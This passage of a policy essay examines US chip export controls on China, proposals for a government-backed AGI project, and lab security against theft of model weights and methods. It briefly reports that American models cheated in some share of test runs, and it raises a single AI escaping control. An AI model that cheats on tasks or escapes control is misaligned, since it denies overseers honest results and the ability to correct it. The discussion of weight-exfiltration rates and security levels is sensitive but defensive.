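| Anthropic, compute if controls tighten | 11 to 1 | 20 months |
| Institute for Progress, new compute with no leaks | 21 to 49 to 1 | 25 to 33 months |

An 11-fold advantage therefore appears to give the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants. The same method gives a 13-month lead for a five-fold advantage, but the AI Futures Project expects Chinese labs to be only three to six months behind. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that they were behind by "several months or more", and Anthropic's own estimate is "at least several months".

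The real lead is shorter than the calculated one partly because Chinese labs copy published methods and distil American models. Both countries also divide their chips among many companies, so the national totals are a poor guide to what the best lab in each can use. If the ratio between the real and calculated leads stayed the same, an 11-fold advantage would give a lead of about four to nine months. This rough extrapolation suggests that chip controls alone won't produce a 12-month lead. The United States would also have to make its models and methods harder to copy.

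### How American chips reach Chinese labs

Smugglers have moved chips into China on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute at the time. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with scheming to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers. In Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the former White House official Feith cites a Reuters report that the company's buyers included two Chinese universities with close ties to the army.

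Renting chips was easier than buying them, because American law covered their sale but not their use over the internet. A Chinese company could train a model in a Malaysian data centre without importing any chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and that much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years.

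Nobody knows how much US compute China rents through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million, including what it rents. Feith told senators in June 2026 that Washington had known about the rental loophole for years without closing it. The Biden administration issued a restriction in its final days, but the Trump administration undid it and had not yet offered a replacement. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend the export controls to rented chips.

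For some months Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell generation, through their subsidiaries abroad. According to Feith, this happened by accident, because the Biden administration had made the ban on such sales part of a broader rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025 without replacing it. The Commerce Department clarified on 31 May 2026 that these sales needed a licence.

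The largest known failure of export controls involved an ally's factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced about three million processor dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through a front company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that they were equivalent to about a million H100s. Some of China's apparent progress in chipmaking therefore came from Taiwan.

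Even small leaks matter because Nvidia makes so much more than Huawei. Suppose that Epoch AI's production figures for 2026 are right, and that some of Nvidia's output ends up working for Chinese companies:

| Share of Nvidia's output that Chinese companies use | Everyone else's new compute relative to China's |
| --- | --- |
| None | 26 to 1 |
| 5% | 11 to 1 |
| 10% | 6.5 to 1 |
| 20% | 3.4 to 1 |

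If Huawei doubled its production and nothing leaked, the ratio would still be 13 to 1. A 5% leak would help China more than that doubling. So for the next few years, enforcement probably matters more than Huawei's progress.

Legal chip sales shrink the American lead, as leaks do. The Institute for Progress calculated that unlimited H200 sales would cut the American advantage in new compute to between 6.7 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule is narrower. Institute for Progress (2026) estimates that it allows up to a million chips, about four times what China could make itself that year. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is higher, and a million H200s would only slightly exceed it.

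In practice, China bought almost no H200 chips. AI Central reports that Beijing told customs agents to block them, and that by April Nvidia had earned nothing from selling them to China.

### Whether the controls backfire

The 2022 restrictions probably made China's existing push for its own chip industry more urgent, and the Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* treats this as a reason to loosen the restrictions. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls, so it doesn't need an embargo to motivate it.

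Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports Feith in one respect, since it shows that offering China chips does not make it give up on making its own. The refusal also fits the critics' account, because a government that has lost a supplier once has good reason not to depend on it again. Opinion in China is divided. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp that wants the best chips available and fears that Chinese AI will fall further behind without them.

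Some forecasts for Chinese production are more optimistic than Epoch AI's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projects that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If Huawei got all of that capacity, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year, but it would still need memory to go with them.

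How much this objection matters depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose that, until 2032, the controls limit China to a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have, but that they also lead it to finish an independent chip industry in 2035 instead of 2040. If the decisive years are 2027 to 2030, the controls are well worth it. If they are 2035 to 2040, the United States will have strengthened its rival at the worst time. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* makes this case for selling more chips. The position is consistent, but the acceleration of 2026 has made its premise less likely.

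Another objection is that Chinese labs can make up for scarce chips with better methods. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek shook confidence in export controls by matching OpenAI's o1 model with a fraction of the compute. Anthropic answers that efficient methods multiply the value of compute rather than replace it. If DeepSeek publishes a technique that halves the cost of training, American labs can use it too, so a five-fold advantage in compute stays the same size.

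Chip controls work for staying ahead of China, but not for keeping it from ever reaching a dangerous capability, because each improvement in efficiency lowers the number of chips that capability requires. For example, controls can delay a Chinese model that finds software vulnerabilities as well as Mythos Preview does, but they probably can't prevent one.

The controls may also explain less of the gap than the hawks think. The AI Futures Project estimates that they make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spend only about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies do. Together these produce a gap of 6.4 to 1, which would still be 4 to 1 without the controls if spending stayed the same. McGuire would dispute the 4 to 1 figure, since he thinks Chinese cloud companies spend so little mainly because they can't buy enough good chips. If so, removing the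 controls would raise their spending too. Chan blames both the controls and a shortage of capital, which seems most plausible.

### Whether the allies would follow

The United States can't run the controls alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. The Netherlands has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, the clearest success of the policy. Amodei and Pottinger quote ASML's chief executive as saying that the restrictions would leave China 10 to 15 years behind in high-end chipmaking.

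The allies have been less willing to restrict sales of less advanced equipment. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China tools, parts and servicing, sometimes taking business from American companies that are barred from selling them. The MATCH Act, a bill, would press both countries to adopt the American rules and, if they refused, would apply American law to foreign equipment that relies on American technology. Amodei calls the bill a good first step, but it is hard to reconcile with his promise that every coalition member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

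Countries that buy AI have their own worries. The Biden administration's last rule let close allies import chips almost freely but set strict caps for most other countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares the two groups to passengers in first class and coach. Trump's team dropped the rule and is assembling its own bloc, Pax Silica. AInauten's *Chinas KI-Fortschritt macht Washingtons Chip-Allianz komplizierter* summarises an Axios report that 35 countries have signed a related declaration, but that experts see America's erratic export controls as a weakness.

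According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. The episode matters to the governments that signed, because a bank in Toronto or Tokyo that had built its defences around one of those models would have had no say in the decision.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January that middle powers should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) report that after Anthropic released Mythos, Canada, Japan and the European Union all sought access to it to protect their financial systems. Their requests show how attractive membership of an AI coalition could be, and also why they might want models that Washington can't switch off.

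The coalition might not stay democratic. In 2025, the United States planned to sell 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. McGuire calculates that those chips would have half the combined processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. Amodei would let less democratic countries join if they renounced AI-powered repression. But someone would have to check that they kept their word, and a country with valuable land, energy or money would be hard to expel.

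Expelling the United States would be harder still. If a future American government used AI against its own citizens, the other members would still depend on it for models and for much of their defence. Their best protection is that the United States depends on them too. It can't make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines, and today it relies heavily on Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. American efforts to bring chipmaking home make sense as insurance against a war over Taiwan, but they would also weaken this protection.

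### From a technical lead to lasting security

Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months to give democracies "breathing room" to set the rules for AI. But in its better scenario, China still reaches the 2028 US level of AI in 2029 or 2030. China would then have less reason to follow any rules it had accepted only because it was behind.

Anthropic answers that the lead would reinforce itself. More countries would join the stronger side, enlarging the market for American AI and attracting the best researchers. Whether this would keep China from catching up is very uncertain. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that experts disagree about whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly or will find catching up increasingly slow and expensive.

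Amodei's original plan ends with the adversary accepting a bargain. But the CCP would decide for China, and the offer is much better for the Chinese people than for the Party. In the 2024 essay, Amodei hopes that democracies will provide AI services that autocracies can't block. These might include, for everyone, an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. China's rulers would gain medicines and economic growth in return for giving their subjects a tool for overthrowing them. The 2026 version is less threatening, but it still requires members to give up AI-powered repression. A government that values its own survival above growth would probably refuse as long as its nuclear weapons kept it safe.

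The events of 1991 are a weak precedent for Amodei's bargain. The Soviet Union broke up from within and never accepted a similar one. Russia kept its nuclear arsenal and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Amodei himself points out that the final triumph of liberal democracy Francis Fukuyama wrote about at the time hasn't happened.

A temporary lead can bring lasting security if the leader uses it to fix something permanently. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Those bugs will stay fixed even after a Chinese lab builds a model that could have found them. Vaccines and better protection for power grids might work the same way. Military superiority doesn't last in this way, because a better drone fleet stops being an advantage once the other side has an equally good one.

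## Calls for a government-backed AGI project

Amodei's coalition would leave the building of AI to private companies. Other hawks want the US government to back the work itself. They usually compare this to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, but the comparison covers at least three different arrangements:

| Form | Who builds the AI | What the government does |
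| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts and priority | Competing private companies | Pays them to go faster and moves them to the front of the queue for scarce supplies |
| Consortium | Companies that merge or share restricted work | Coordinates them, vets their staff and controls military use |
| State-run project | The government | Employs or commands the researchers and owns the result |

The US-China commission has proposed the first form. Aschenbrenner expects something like the second but doesn't rule out the third. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a milder consortium whose members would have clearance to do restricted research. Every AI company under US jurisdiction would have to disclose medium- or high-risk research. The commission also invokes the Manhattan Project, but its aim is speed rather than safety.

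### "The Project"

In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The labs might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies.

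He presents this mainly as a forecast. He thinks Washington will act late and clumsily, after a scare such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or the discovery of Chinese spies in an American lab. His precedent is March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks of officials dismissing fears about Covid.

But he also thinks a government project would be better than leaving superintelligence to private companies. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise", he writes. He argues that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, whoever commands it could overthrow the government, so a chief executive should not control it any more than the nuclear arsenal. He says that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the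 first time they were tested. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back five days later.

His second reason is secrecy. He doubts that any private company could withstand an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence, and thinks this alone makes a government project necessary. The third is safety. Labs have commercial reasons to hurry, and none can safely pause unless the others do. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety results look ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen the model weights. He thinks regulation would be too slow for such decisions, though he isn't confident that a government project would make them well.

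A footnote in the chapter undermines the argument about command. Aschenbrenner points out that a chief executive wouldn't need employees' help to seize power, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same applies to a president. One of the safeguards Aschenbrenner relies on is that generals can refuse illegal orders, but this works only while the president needs generals. Aschenbrenner also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, and that Congress should know about the project, unlike in the 1940s, when even the vice president did not know about the bomb. Both measures are sensible, but neither would stop a president who already controlled the AI.

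Aschenbrenner admits that hardly anyone has worked out how such a project should be organised. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025), the longest attempt since then, has more than 25 pages on security but only five on the chain of command and about one on who would own the project.

The forecast has not come true yet, though it has until the end of 2028. In May 2026, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked Aschenbrenner's predictions and found most of the technical ones correct or on course and most of the political ones neither. The labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars in spending, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defence, to set up a project. Several of the shocks that were supposed to prompt the government to act have already happened, including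 AI that writes most of the leading labs' code and agents that attack other companies' computers. The government has responded to them in other ways.

### What the commission asked for

The US-China commission made an AGI project the first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the wording, which asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Behind the dramatic name were two fairly ordinary instruments, which MeriTalk describes:

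- Multiyear contracting authority would let the executive branch make long commitments to AI, cloud and data centre companies.
- A "DX" rating from the Pentagon would apply to the things those companies need. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before any others. According to USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), the aim was to give the project "national priority".

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, told Axios that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as he said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had. Fellow commissioner Jacob Helberg suggested in a Reuters story carried by ThePrint that the government could also speed up permits for data centres.

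Kuiken's main reason was that the United States should always assume China might be further ahead than it looks, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to find out. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was more worried about American complacency than about a lack of regulation. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. That is a good answer to who should have AGI, but it doesn't address whether people could control it at all, which was what Axios had asked.

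Kuiken's reason is also too broad. If a lack of evidence never counts against the existence of a Chinese crash programme, the United States should start its own in every important technology. The commission later applied the same reasoning to quantum computing. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) "presumes" that China is racing to build a quantum computer that can break encryption and is probably hiding its best work. It therefore asks Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, with significant funding.

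None of the nine key recommendations the commission published that year was for an AGI project. The first was for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. A tenth, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex and may repeat the commission's request for an AGI project.

The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's efforts to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary of the report's 30 recommendations does not include an AGI project. The AI proposals it describes are defensive. Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before Americans could use them for sensitive purposes. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to prove that their sales did not use up manufacturing capacity,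 memory or packaging that American AI needs.

Like the DX rating of 2024, that last proposal is meant to get scarce components to American AI companies first. The DX rating would move those companies up the queue, while the proposal would move Chinese customers down it. The rest of the AGI project no longer seems to be a priority for the commission, even though its supporters Schriver and Kuiken are now chair and vice chair.

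The commission's view of the competition has broadened, though. If the USCC staff paper on the two "loops" is right that China's open models and its factories strengthen each other, being first to AGI matters less. Hal Brands, a member of the commission in 2025, has since argued that the United States can slow AI down and stay ahead of China.

### What Washington has done

The Trump administration has taken several large steps on AI, some with names that suggest an AGI project. Any of the three forms of project would require the government to fund AGI development or take charge of it.

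| Action | What it does | How close it comes to an AGI project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Sets national goals, such as building the world's best scientific datasets for AI | Supports the industry in general |
| Genesis Mission (November 2025) | Builds a government AI platform that uses scientific datasets | State-led, but for doing science with AI |
| Executive order (June 2026) | Gives the government early access to the best models | Oversight of models that companies build |
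| Export controls on Anthropic (June 2026) | Made the company withdraw two models | Control over release, with no public funding |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Companies promise to check themselves | Voluntary self-regulation |
| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | Leads federal work on AI | Could become the office that runs a project |

The Atlantic Council describes both 2025 initiatives in terms of scientific data. Although the Genesis Mission looks most like a Manhattan Project, since the government runs it and it has a grand scientific purpose, it is a platform that uses AI to help researchers find new materials or drugs. It would be worth building even if nobody ever reached AGI.

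In June 2026 the US government moved to control the models themselves. According to Lawfare, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing system. That month the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

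On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and company board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

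The name is misleading. In an order signed the same day, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI of any kind, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), so an official document about "super intelligence" may be about chatbots.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead American efforts on AI (Clark, 2026, *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord*). The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. Putting the intelligence chief in charge would fit Aschenbrenner's prediction that the national security state would get involved. But the task force will become an AGI project only if it gets money, chips and orders to build something.

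None of these actions amounts to government backing for an AGI project. The commission wanted the government to fund AGI and said little about controlling it. The government has instead left the funding to private investors and taken some control over which models the public can use.

The government stopped the release of two models without owning the company that made them, which weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that only a government project can put elected officials in charge. But he worries most about what happens inside a lab before any release. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion could do a great deal with a model it never released, and the power to block releases would not prevent that.

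### How well the Manhattan Project comparison fits

Only a government would pay for atomic bombs in 1942 because nobody could sell them, but AI companies have customers and investors. Aschenbrenner puts peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project and on Apollo at about 0.4% of American GDP each, which The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* converts to about $100 billion a year today. The four largest American cloud companies plan to spend more than six times that in 2026. Kuiken is right that the Manhattan Project relied on contracts with industry, but the government owned the factories and the bombs, whereas his plan would leave the AI in private hands.

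In July 2025, Berg and Ho's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI, estimated that a publicly funded national project could bring forward the growth of training compute by two years. If training compute otherwise grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, two years of growth would multiply it by about 18. Projects of AI's *Could the U.S. Launch a Manhattan Project for Artificial Intelligence?* puts the result at 10,000 times the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by 2027. Private spending has risen so much since July 2025 that the same budget would now add less.

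A project could also pool the chips that companies already have. If five labs with equal amounts of compute merged, the combined lab would have five times as much as each had before, an increase that would otherwise take about 13 months at the same growth rate. That is a large gain for a country whose lead is only several months.

Merging would take time, however, and a government project might be slow. If negotiations, security clearances and relocation stop research for six months, seven months of the gain remain. If the project then works at three-quarters of the labs' old pace, it loses another three months a year, which wipes out the remaining gain in two years and four months. Pooling therefore makes most sense for a short project. The calculation also overstates the gain from merging, because the labs need many of their chips to serve the customers who pay for the rest.

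An AGI project would also lack the Manhattan Project's clear goal. Physicists knew what the bomb had to do, and a desert test would show whether it worked, but there is no such test for AGI. The commission's definition mixed AI that equals people with AI that surpasses the best of them at everything, and the two might arrive years apart. A contract needs a more precise definition, such as a system that can do all the work of an AI lab's research staff.

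*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AGI may come from a huge increase in investment and may be essential to military competition, but denies that this makes a state takeover inevitable. The essay compares AI with electricity, aerospace and the internet. A reader objects that those industries, unlike nuclear weapons, had no single hard step that a government could control. Enriching uranium is difficult and easy to monitor, and the reader thinks giant data centres play the same role for AI.

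Chip controls work because AI depends on data centres. But better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a project would also have to keep its algorithms secret. A finished model would be easier to use if stolen than the design of a bomb, because the thief would need only enough chips to run it, whereas a bomb design still requires enriched uranium.

A government AGI project would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. Satellites can see the data centres, and the researchers are well known. If hundreds of them stopped publishing and moved to a remote site, China would notice. Soviet spies learned a great deal even about the Manhattan Project, though most Americans had never heard of it.

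The Manhattan Project's history also contains a warning about racing. The scientists who pressed for the project feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By 1942, Germany had given up on building one in time for the war, but American investigators did not confirm this until late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

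Hawks can fairly say that starting the project was reasonable given what the Americans knew, and Kuiken's reasoning about surprise would have supported it. But the original reason for the project disappeared well before it ended, and by then the project had its own momentum. An AGI project started because China might be racing would need a way to stop or slow down if China turned out not to be.

### One project or several

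If the government backed an AGI project, it would have to decide whether to merge the labs. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, the fullest discussion of this question, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) tentatively conclude that merging them would be bad because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are very uncertain, and Forethought, which published the paper, labels it a rough research note.

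A merger would make it much easier to pause, because no lab would have to worry about losing its place to an American rival. A single project could use the whole national lead to work on safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, an AI race also usually becomes safer with fewer teams. This is an advantage over the commission's plan, which would pay competing companies to go faster and give none of them a reason to stop.

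Security is a weaker argument for merging the labs if the government can help protect them separately. Suppose each of five labs has a 20% chance of losing its best model to spies, and that one theft is enough to erase the American lead. The chance of at least one theft is 67%, if the risks are independent. A merger alone would cut that to 20%. If the government instead helped each lab cut its own risk to 5%, the combined risk would be 23%, nearly as low. Doing both would bring it to 5%. In this example, the government could get most of the benefit without a merger. A single project would also be the only target, and a spy who got in might be able to take everything.

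Having several labs lets outsiders compare how careful each one is. Gray Swan found that American models cheated in between 0.8% and 62.8% of runs, so customers and officials know that some developers do far better than others. If one classified project replaced these labs, outsiders could not test its models or compare them with a competitor's. A researcher who thinks a lab is reckless can also join a competitor or found one, as Amodei and others did when they left OpenAI to start Anthropic. If the labs merged, that researcher would have to stay or give up the work.

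On the other hand, five careful labs and one careless one may be more dangerous than a single project of average care, because one AI that escapes control could be enough to cause a disaster. Competition on safety helps only if it improves the worst lab as well as the best, and so far it has left very large differences between labs. A government could address this by setting a minimum safety standard for every lab, which again doesn't require merging them.

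Supporters of a project answer the worry about power by saying that elected officials are more accountable than company executives. That is true as long as Congress, the courts and the press can find out what the officials are doing, which a secret project would make difficult. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information even about the voluntary framework of June 2026.

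Separate companies can also refuse the government and take it to court, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. In a state-run project, the same people might have objected internally and been overruled. Having several private labs is not an ideal safeguard, since any of them could become dangerously powerful, but it gives the government and each lab some protection against the others.

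Aschenbrenner hopes that allies would provide a further check. He suggests a pact like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. The precedent is not encouraging, since Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, once the United States had the bomb, and Britain gave up its veto two years later. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) looks at a more thorough alternative, in which several governments would develop AGI together from the start, but Forethought does not currently plan to continue most of that work.

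Hadshar and Davidson argue that a merger might widen the American lead so much that China gave up, or it might push China to speed up and cancel the advantage. The second looks more likely if the speed comes from pooling chips, because China could copy that quickly. Its chips are spread over many small sites, and the Party can order companies to share them. If both countries merged five equal labs, each would gain 13 months and the American lead would not change, but both would now have a national project with its own momentum. If Chan is right that Beijing's aim today is to spread AI through the economy, an American project could change its mind.

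The case for a merger is strongest if AGI is very close, China can't respond in time, and the United States intends to spend the extra months on safety. It is weak if the project is meant to go as fast as possible, because merging would give up the benefits of having several labs and gain only speed that China might match.

Hadshar and Davidson would rather improve both possible outcomes than push for either. Congress could start on this now by giving labs legal permission to coordinate a pause, and by deciding who could give orders to the government's most powerful AI, who could countermand them, and when a national project would have to end. If Aschenbrenner is right that a project will begin in a sudden panic, there won't be time to work out these rules once it starts.

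## Securing the labs against theft

Any American AGI project would also speed up China if China could copy the results. If Chinese labs obtained every American model and method three months after American labs finished it, the United States could never be more than three months ahead, however much it spent or however fast its labs worked.

Hawks believe the US must secure its AI labs to win the race. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that China's leading AGI labs would in effect be the ones in San Francisco and London, because China could steal their work. He thought stolen methods could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten times larger, which would undo much of what export controls achieve.

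### What a rival can take

| What the rival gets | What it can do | Main defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Run the finished model at once, without its safeguards | Isolate the machines that hold the file and limit how fast data can leave them |
| Research methods | Build better models of its own for years | Let few people know each method, and vet them |
| A model's answers (distillation) | Train its own model to imitate them | Find and block the accounts that collect them |

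A leading model's weights can take up terabytes, which makes them harder to steal. Suppose the file is one terabyte and the only link out of the building carries 10 kilobytes a second, or roughly 1,700 words. A thief who had taken over the whole link would need more than three years to copy the model. But a company with millions of customers needs a faster link. If its model writes a million words a second, the link has to carry about six megabytes a second, and the theft would take about two days. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports a heated debate among security experts over limiting outgoing data in this way. Some considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate use.

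Research methods have no such protection, because some fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 ways to steal or leak these methods, from hacking to careless talk at a party. Their main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing the research so that each person knows only the part they need. They argue that a good method can be more valuable than any single model, because a rival can use it in every later model.

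Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent is from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. A German physicist got the same measurement wrong, and the German programme turned to heavy water instead. Secrecy worked there because Germany had no source who could correct the mistake, but it worked much less well against Soviet spies.

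Some people doubt that stolen training methods would be enough, since large training runs also depend on unwritten practical skill. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese labs can acquire this skill by training large models of their own, and the models they have built since 2024 support his view. But a thief also needs chips to use these methods, so export controls make them less valuable to steal.

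### The warning of 2024

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP within 12 to 24 months. He was thinking especially of new training methods such as reinforcement learning. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research.

The known incidents are less dramatic:

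- A Google engineer copied the company's AI files into Apple's Notes app, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He took over 500 documents, by Thiergart's count (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres.
- In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026).
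- In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

None of these is known to have given China a leading model's weights or a key method. Yet the kind of breakthrough Aschenbrenner had in mind reached China quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched it in January 2025. Better security might not have prevented this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

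The prediction was therefore roughly right about how fast ideas would spread. Public evidence doesn't show that spies were responsible, but it doesn't rule that out either, because a good spy leaves no trace. Aschenbrenner points out that the Google engineer attracted suspicion only when he began running start-ups in China. We also can't infer much from Chinese models still being behind, since a lab that had every American method could be behind for lack of chips.

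### RAND's five levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
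| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the bottom two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

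Leading labs have improved their security, but it is probably still well short of what the hawks want. In 2024 Google DeepMind put itself at the lowest level of its own scale, with only basic measures. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them broadly at SL3 a year later. Both are outsiders' estimates. Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure, which lets its machines run only programs on an approved list. But as AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights* pointed out, Anthropic did not claim that its main security standard would stop state programmes that specifically target the company.

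The most detailed plan for the top level comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by a task force that includes security staff from the labs. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design allows no connection to outside networks. The weights sit in inner zones that run only approved code, and anyone moving a large amount of data between zones has to carry it on encrypted drives. This could prevent companies from training one model across several sites, as they do now.

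Money is probably not the main obstacle. A proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres in the tens of billions of dollars. A $40 billion bill would be about 6% of what the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. But a company that pays for this security by itself shares the benefit with the whole country, while its competitors can spend the same money on better models. IFP therefore wants the government to fund the technology and own the buildings, with companies helping to run them.

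Time is a bigger problem. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching it could take five years of research and development. The task force wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. If Amodei is right that a "country of geniuses" is only a year or two away, SL5 may arrive too late. Leading commercial chip designs also don't yet protect against physical tampering.

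### Whether a government project would be safer

Aschenbrenner's security argument for a government project rests partly on an unnamed expert's estimate. The expert thought that if China made stealing AGI weights its top priority, it could probably succeed even after a private crash programme on security. The expert also thought that only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%.

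Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, studied what securing such a project would take. They think spies from China and other countries have probably penetrated the leading labs already. Merging those labs would therefore bring the spies into the project unless it vetted everyone again.

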